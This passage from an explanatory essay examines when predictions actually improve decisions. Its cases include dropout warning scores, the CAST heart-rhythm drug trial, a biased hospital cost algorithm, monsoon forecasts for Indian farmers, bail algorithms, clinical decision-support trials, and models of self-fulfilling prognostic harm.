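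About two-thirds of schools logged on regularly, and restricting the analysis to active users didn't make the result clearer. The state advised schools to look at high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state gave them no set instructions for acting on the scores and didn't systematically record what schools did. A counsellor could learn that a student had a 70% chance of graduating, but not whether tutoring, a bus pass or a different school would raise it.

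Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could have chosen students just as well without individual scores. If tutoring raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, a thousand places will produce about 50 extra graduates whether the students start with a 60% chance or an 85% chance. The state needs to avoid giving places to students who would graduate anyway, and it can do that by picking schools with low graduation rates. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

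This argument holds only if tutoring helps all these students about equally. If it helped the highest-risk students much more, individual scores would be more useful. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

Randomised trials of similar systems have had somewhat more encouraging short-term results. In one, researchers assigned about half of 73 Midwestern schools to use an early warning system for a year. Perdomo and colleagues report a small fall in chronic absence and no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that such systems can also reduce course failure. Neither chronic absence nor course failure is a direct measure of graduation, which takes years to observe.

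### Better results on the wrong target

People who survive a heart attack are more likely to die later if their hearts often produce extra beats. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats, and many expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

Debra Echt and colleagues reported the main results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). The researchers first gave patients a drug and checked that it suppressed their extra heartbeats. They then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to keep taking encainide or flecainide and 743 to take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 taking the placebo.

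The drugs reduced extra heartbeats, the proxy for risk, in every patient in the drug group, but these patients died at more than twice the rate of those not given the drugs. Extra beats were a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs that suppressed them could also provoke fatal rhythms. Measuring the extra beats more precisely would have made the drugs look even more effective.

A doctor would have struggled to discover this from her own patients. Among 20 patients taking the drugs for ten months, she could expect 1.7 deaths instead of 0.7, and one extra death might not have seemed unusual because heart attack survivors sometimes die anyway. The researchers could detect the harm because they compared deaths in large, randomly assigned groups.

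*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, describes a different misleading target. They studied nearly 50,000 patients at a large American hospital that used commercial software to choose people for a programme of extra care. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

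The algorithm's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients therefore tended to be sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

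Predicting cost more accurately would have preserved this gap. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on the same records to predict different things. Black patients made up 14% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Working with the software's maker, they found that a target combining health and cost reduced their measure of bias by 84%. These results are calculations from records, and the study didn't test whether choosing patients this way made them healthier.

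The two cases call for different remedies. The hospital already had data closer to what it wanted, so it could change the target without collecting more, but the heart doctors had to wait to see which patients died.

### A forecast that farmers could use

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana have to decide how much land to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An early monsoon makes it worth planting more because the growing season is longer. *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of a monsoon forecast issued about 40 days before the rains.

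They divided 250 villages into three groups. Households in 100 villages received the forecast, those in 50 received an offer of crop insurance, and those in the other 100 received nothing. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary that includes later results, gives a total of 1,240 households.

The researchers asked farmers when they expected the monsoon before giving them the forecast. The forecast predicted an average start date, so whether it was good or bad news depended on what each farmer had expected. Afterward, the expectations of farmers who received it were 27% closer to the forecast date than those of farmers in the comparison villages.

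| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast meant | Change in land planted |
|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | Bad news: a shorter season than expected | −22% |
| The forecast date | No news | No clear change |
| A late monsoon | Good news: a longer season than expected | +21% |

The value of information would lead us to expect this, because farmers whose beliefs already matched the forecast had no reason to change their plans. Averaging over all farmers would have hidden most of the effect, since the increases and decreases in planting partly cancelled out.

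The insurance protected farmers against a bad season without telling them whether one was coming. Burlig and colleagues found that insured farmers invested more on average but didn't change their mix of crops.

The effect on profits is harder to judge because severe floods hit the area. Among farmers not affected by flooding, J-PAL reports that profits rose by about $493 for those who got good news and fell by $341 for those who got bad news, though both estimates are imprecise. The farmers who got bad news had planted less, and there is some evidence that they put more effort into other businesses, so any gain to them had to come from outside farming.

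In their revised analysis, Burlig and colleagues found that an index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations across all the farmers who received forecasts. Most of the rise came from food consumption, which was 7% higher per person than in the comparison villages. Consumption there averaged $13.22 per person over 30 days, so the gain was a little under a dollar a month. That is modest, but sending a forecast is cheap. J-PAL estimates that the welfare gain was slightly more than half as large as that from a large irrigation scheme.

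The trial covered one season, in which the forecast was very accurate. Tests on the past fifty years suggest the forecast is right about 73% of the time. When it is wrong, farmers who trust it may plant too much or too little. The trial therefore shows that a correct forecast can help, but it gives less evidence about the average benefit over many years.

In 2025 a government-led programme sent monsoon forecasts to 38 million Indian farmers. A small gain per household could add up to a large total, so measuring the benefit over several seasons is important.

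### Simulated gains and tested ones

American judges decide whether to release people who are waiting for trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. They used records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013.

Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that ranking defendants by the algorithm's predictions could reduce crime, chiefly failures to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Both gains are simulated, since no judge used the algorithm to make these decisions.

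The calculation is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can remove the 10 defendants the algorithm rates riskiest from the lenient judge's 90, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so the records show who appeared in court.

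This is good evidence that the algorithm ranks defendants better than judges do. But the large headline figures also depend on assumptions about the people judges jailed, and on courts following the ranking. Judges may ignore it, or care about things it leaves out, such as whether a defendant will threaten a witness.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), by Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Researchers gave a judge a risk score in some cases and withheld it in others. They found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The trial shows that simulated gains can disappear if people make much the same decisions as before. The score was simpler than Kleinberg's algorithm, so the trial doesn't show that a better one would fail.

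Recent medical trials have also measured more than accuracy. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Robert Korom, Sarah Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. They randomly gave some clinicians a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the model said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, but this difference could be due to chance.

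Most patients at such clinics recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect with this question. Fewer errors are a reason to expect better health, particularly over longer periods or among sicker patients, but researchers still have to measure whether health improves.

MASAI, a trial of breast screening with about 106,000 Swedish women, measured an outcome closer to the one that matters. Software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, and only the scans rated riskiest went to two radiologists, instead of all of them. This cut reading work by 44%. According to the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings with the software, compared with 1.76 under the usual method.

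Some cancers that appear between screenings are ones that radiologists missed, so the rate of these cancers is better evidence than the number found at screening. The difference in the rates could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that the new method was not much worse. The clearest benefit of prediction here was saving skilled people's time. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die with the new method.

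### How an accurate prediction can cause harm

The dropout scores were accurate but may have had no effect. Accurate predictions can also make people worse off, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It trains a model on past records to predict who will survive six months, and then treats only the patients predicted to survive that long. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the model correctly predicts that patients who have them are less likely to survive six months. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most from it.

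Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Radiotherapy doesn't improve survival for patients with slow tumours, but it doubles the chance of survival for those with fast ones.

| | Slow tumours | Fast tumours | Total surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 60% survive | 40% survive | |
| Before: all patients treated | 60 survive | 40 survive | 100 |
| After: only slow tumours treated | 60 survive | 20 survive | 80 |

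Twenty more patients die, yet the model now seems better at telling survivors from patients who die. A standard measure of this is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups. If the hospital had treated only the patients with fast tumours, 100 patients would have survived and the other 100 would have avoided the side effects.

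The model estimates how long patients like the one being assessed live under the hospital's present treatment, but the hospital needed to know how much longer they would live with treatment than without it. In Pearl's terms, the hospital used an observational prediction to answer an interventional question.

A hospital that judges a model by its AUC might also scrap one that helps patients. Suppose a model correctly predicts heart attacks in 20 of 100 high-risk patients and 5 of 100 low-risk ones. Doctors give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk, so only 10 of them have heart attacks. Preventing the other ten lowers the model's AUC from 0.67 to 0.59.

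The hospital can't find out which case it is in by checking calibration, which means whether events happen as often as the model predicts. Calibration has become worse in both the cancer and heart examples. In the cancer example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after people act on it can't have improved treatment. Either the model changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

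These proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients, where doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that using a model could harm patients while its AUC rose, even without extreme treatment effects, but they didn't measure how often this happens in hospitals. They recommend giving the model to randomly chosen groups of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Developers can also predict each patient's outcome under each available treatment, though that requires causal assumptions or experiments.

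### Learning from a tool whose data one misunderstands

*2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) models a thoughtful doctor who doesn't follow a fixed cut-off. She uses a prediction to revise her beliefs about how well a drug works, and then chooses a dose. She applies Bayes's rule perfectly, but she doesn't see the records that the prediction tool was trained on.

The same prediction can support opposite treatment choices, depending on how the doctor believes past patients were treated. Suppose a tool predicts that a patient has two months to live. A stronger treatment might help him if similar patients in the past received very little treatment. But if they received the strongest treatment available, it may be kinder to spare him the side effects.

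A simplified version of the simulation shows how this can help or harm. A patient of average weight would live 4 months without the drug, and each unit of it adds 1 month. Similar patients in the past received 12 units on average, so the tool correctly predicts 16 months. The doctor knows that the patient would live 4 months without the drug. She must choose between 10 and 20 units, and she gives 20 only if she expects the extra 10 to add more than 5 months.

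| What the doctor gets wrong | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks each unit adds only 0.3 months | Gives 10 units; the patient lives 14 months | Infers that each unit adds 1 month and gives 20; the patient lives 24 months |
| She thinks past patients received 30 units | Gives 20 units; the patient lives 24 months | Infers that each unit adds only 0.4 months and gives 10; the patient lives 14 months |

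In both cases the tool attributes 12 months of survival to the drug, and the doctor divides this by the dose she thinks past patients received. If she is right about the dose, she corrects her mistake about the drug. If she is sure of the wrong dose, she replaces a correct belief about the drug with a false one, and the patient loses ten months even though the prediction is accurate and her reasoning is sound.

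Nyberg and colleagues found both effects in their full simulations, where the doctor was uncertain about several quantities at once. Some mistaken beliefs had to be extreme before they changed her decision. When the tool used a slightly wrong equation, a moderate mistake about the patients' characteristics could also do harm.

Good's theorem doesn't rule out this harm, because it relies on the doctor's own beliefs, including her false one about the dose. She could avoid the harm if the tool's makers told her how they had chosen the training data and how doctors had treated the patients in it. Nyberg and colleagues also suggest asking doctors about their beliefs before giving them a tool, then running simulations to find which of those beliefs would lead to worse decisions.

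The simulations use invented data, a simple linear model and a single prediction. Real doctors don't follow Bayes's rule exactly, and many might ignore a surprising prediction instead of rethinking the drug. A doctor who saw many predictions and outcomes might also discover her mistake, but if she had switched everyone to the lower dose, she would have no patients on the higher dose for comparison.

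### Comparing the cases

The table sets out where each of the six main cases succeeded or failed.

| Case | Did an effective action exist? | Could the information change it? | Was the target the true objective? | Did feedback arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart catheters | Not known | Yes, treatment changed for 80% of patients | No, pressure and blood flow stood in for survival | Yes, but decades after doctors adopted them |
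| Dropout warnings | Not known; schools chose their own responses | Yes, in schools that used them | Mostly, since they predicted graduation | Slowly, and without records of what schools did |
| Heart-rhythm drugs | No, the drugs raised deaths | Yes, doctors prescribed to suppress extra beats | No, extra beats stood in for the risk of death | Yes, after patients had been treated for ten months on average |
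| Hospital cost scores | The study did not test the extra care | Yes, they helped decide who got it | No, cost stood in for need | Only when researchers compared scores with illness |
| Monsoon forecasts | Yes, farmers could plant more or less | Yes, for farmers who had expected another date | Nearly, since the date affects the harvest | Yes, after one season |
| Bail predictions | Yes, judges could jail or release | Only in simulation | Partly, since judges may have other aims | Only for defendants whom judges released |

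The monsoon forecast, the clearest success, did well on all four points. Farmers already knew how to respond to an early or late season and needed only to know when the monsoon would arrive. In the catheter trial, doctors had plenty of measurements but no response known to save lives, and a more accurate catheter would not have given them one.

The failures also need different fixes. Wisconsin needed to find out which kinds of help keep students in school, while the hospital needed to predict illness instead of cost. More of the same data would have helped little in either case, although the hospital could use its existing records to predict illness.

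Feedback matters partly because it can reveal a failure on one of the other points. CAST showed within two years of enrolling its first patients that a plausible treatment was killing people. Wisconsin ran its warning system from 2012 to 2023, and researchers had to estimate its effect afterwards from students near a cut-off. The state could have introduced the system in a randomly chosen half of its districts and compared graduation rates from 2017, when the first eighth-graders would have been due to graduate.
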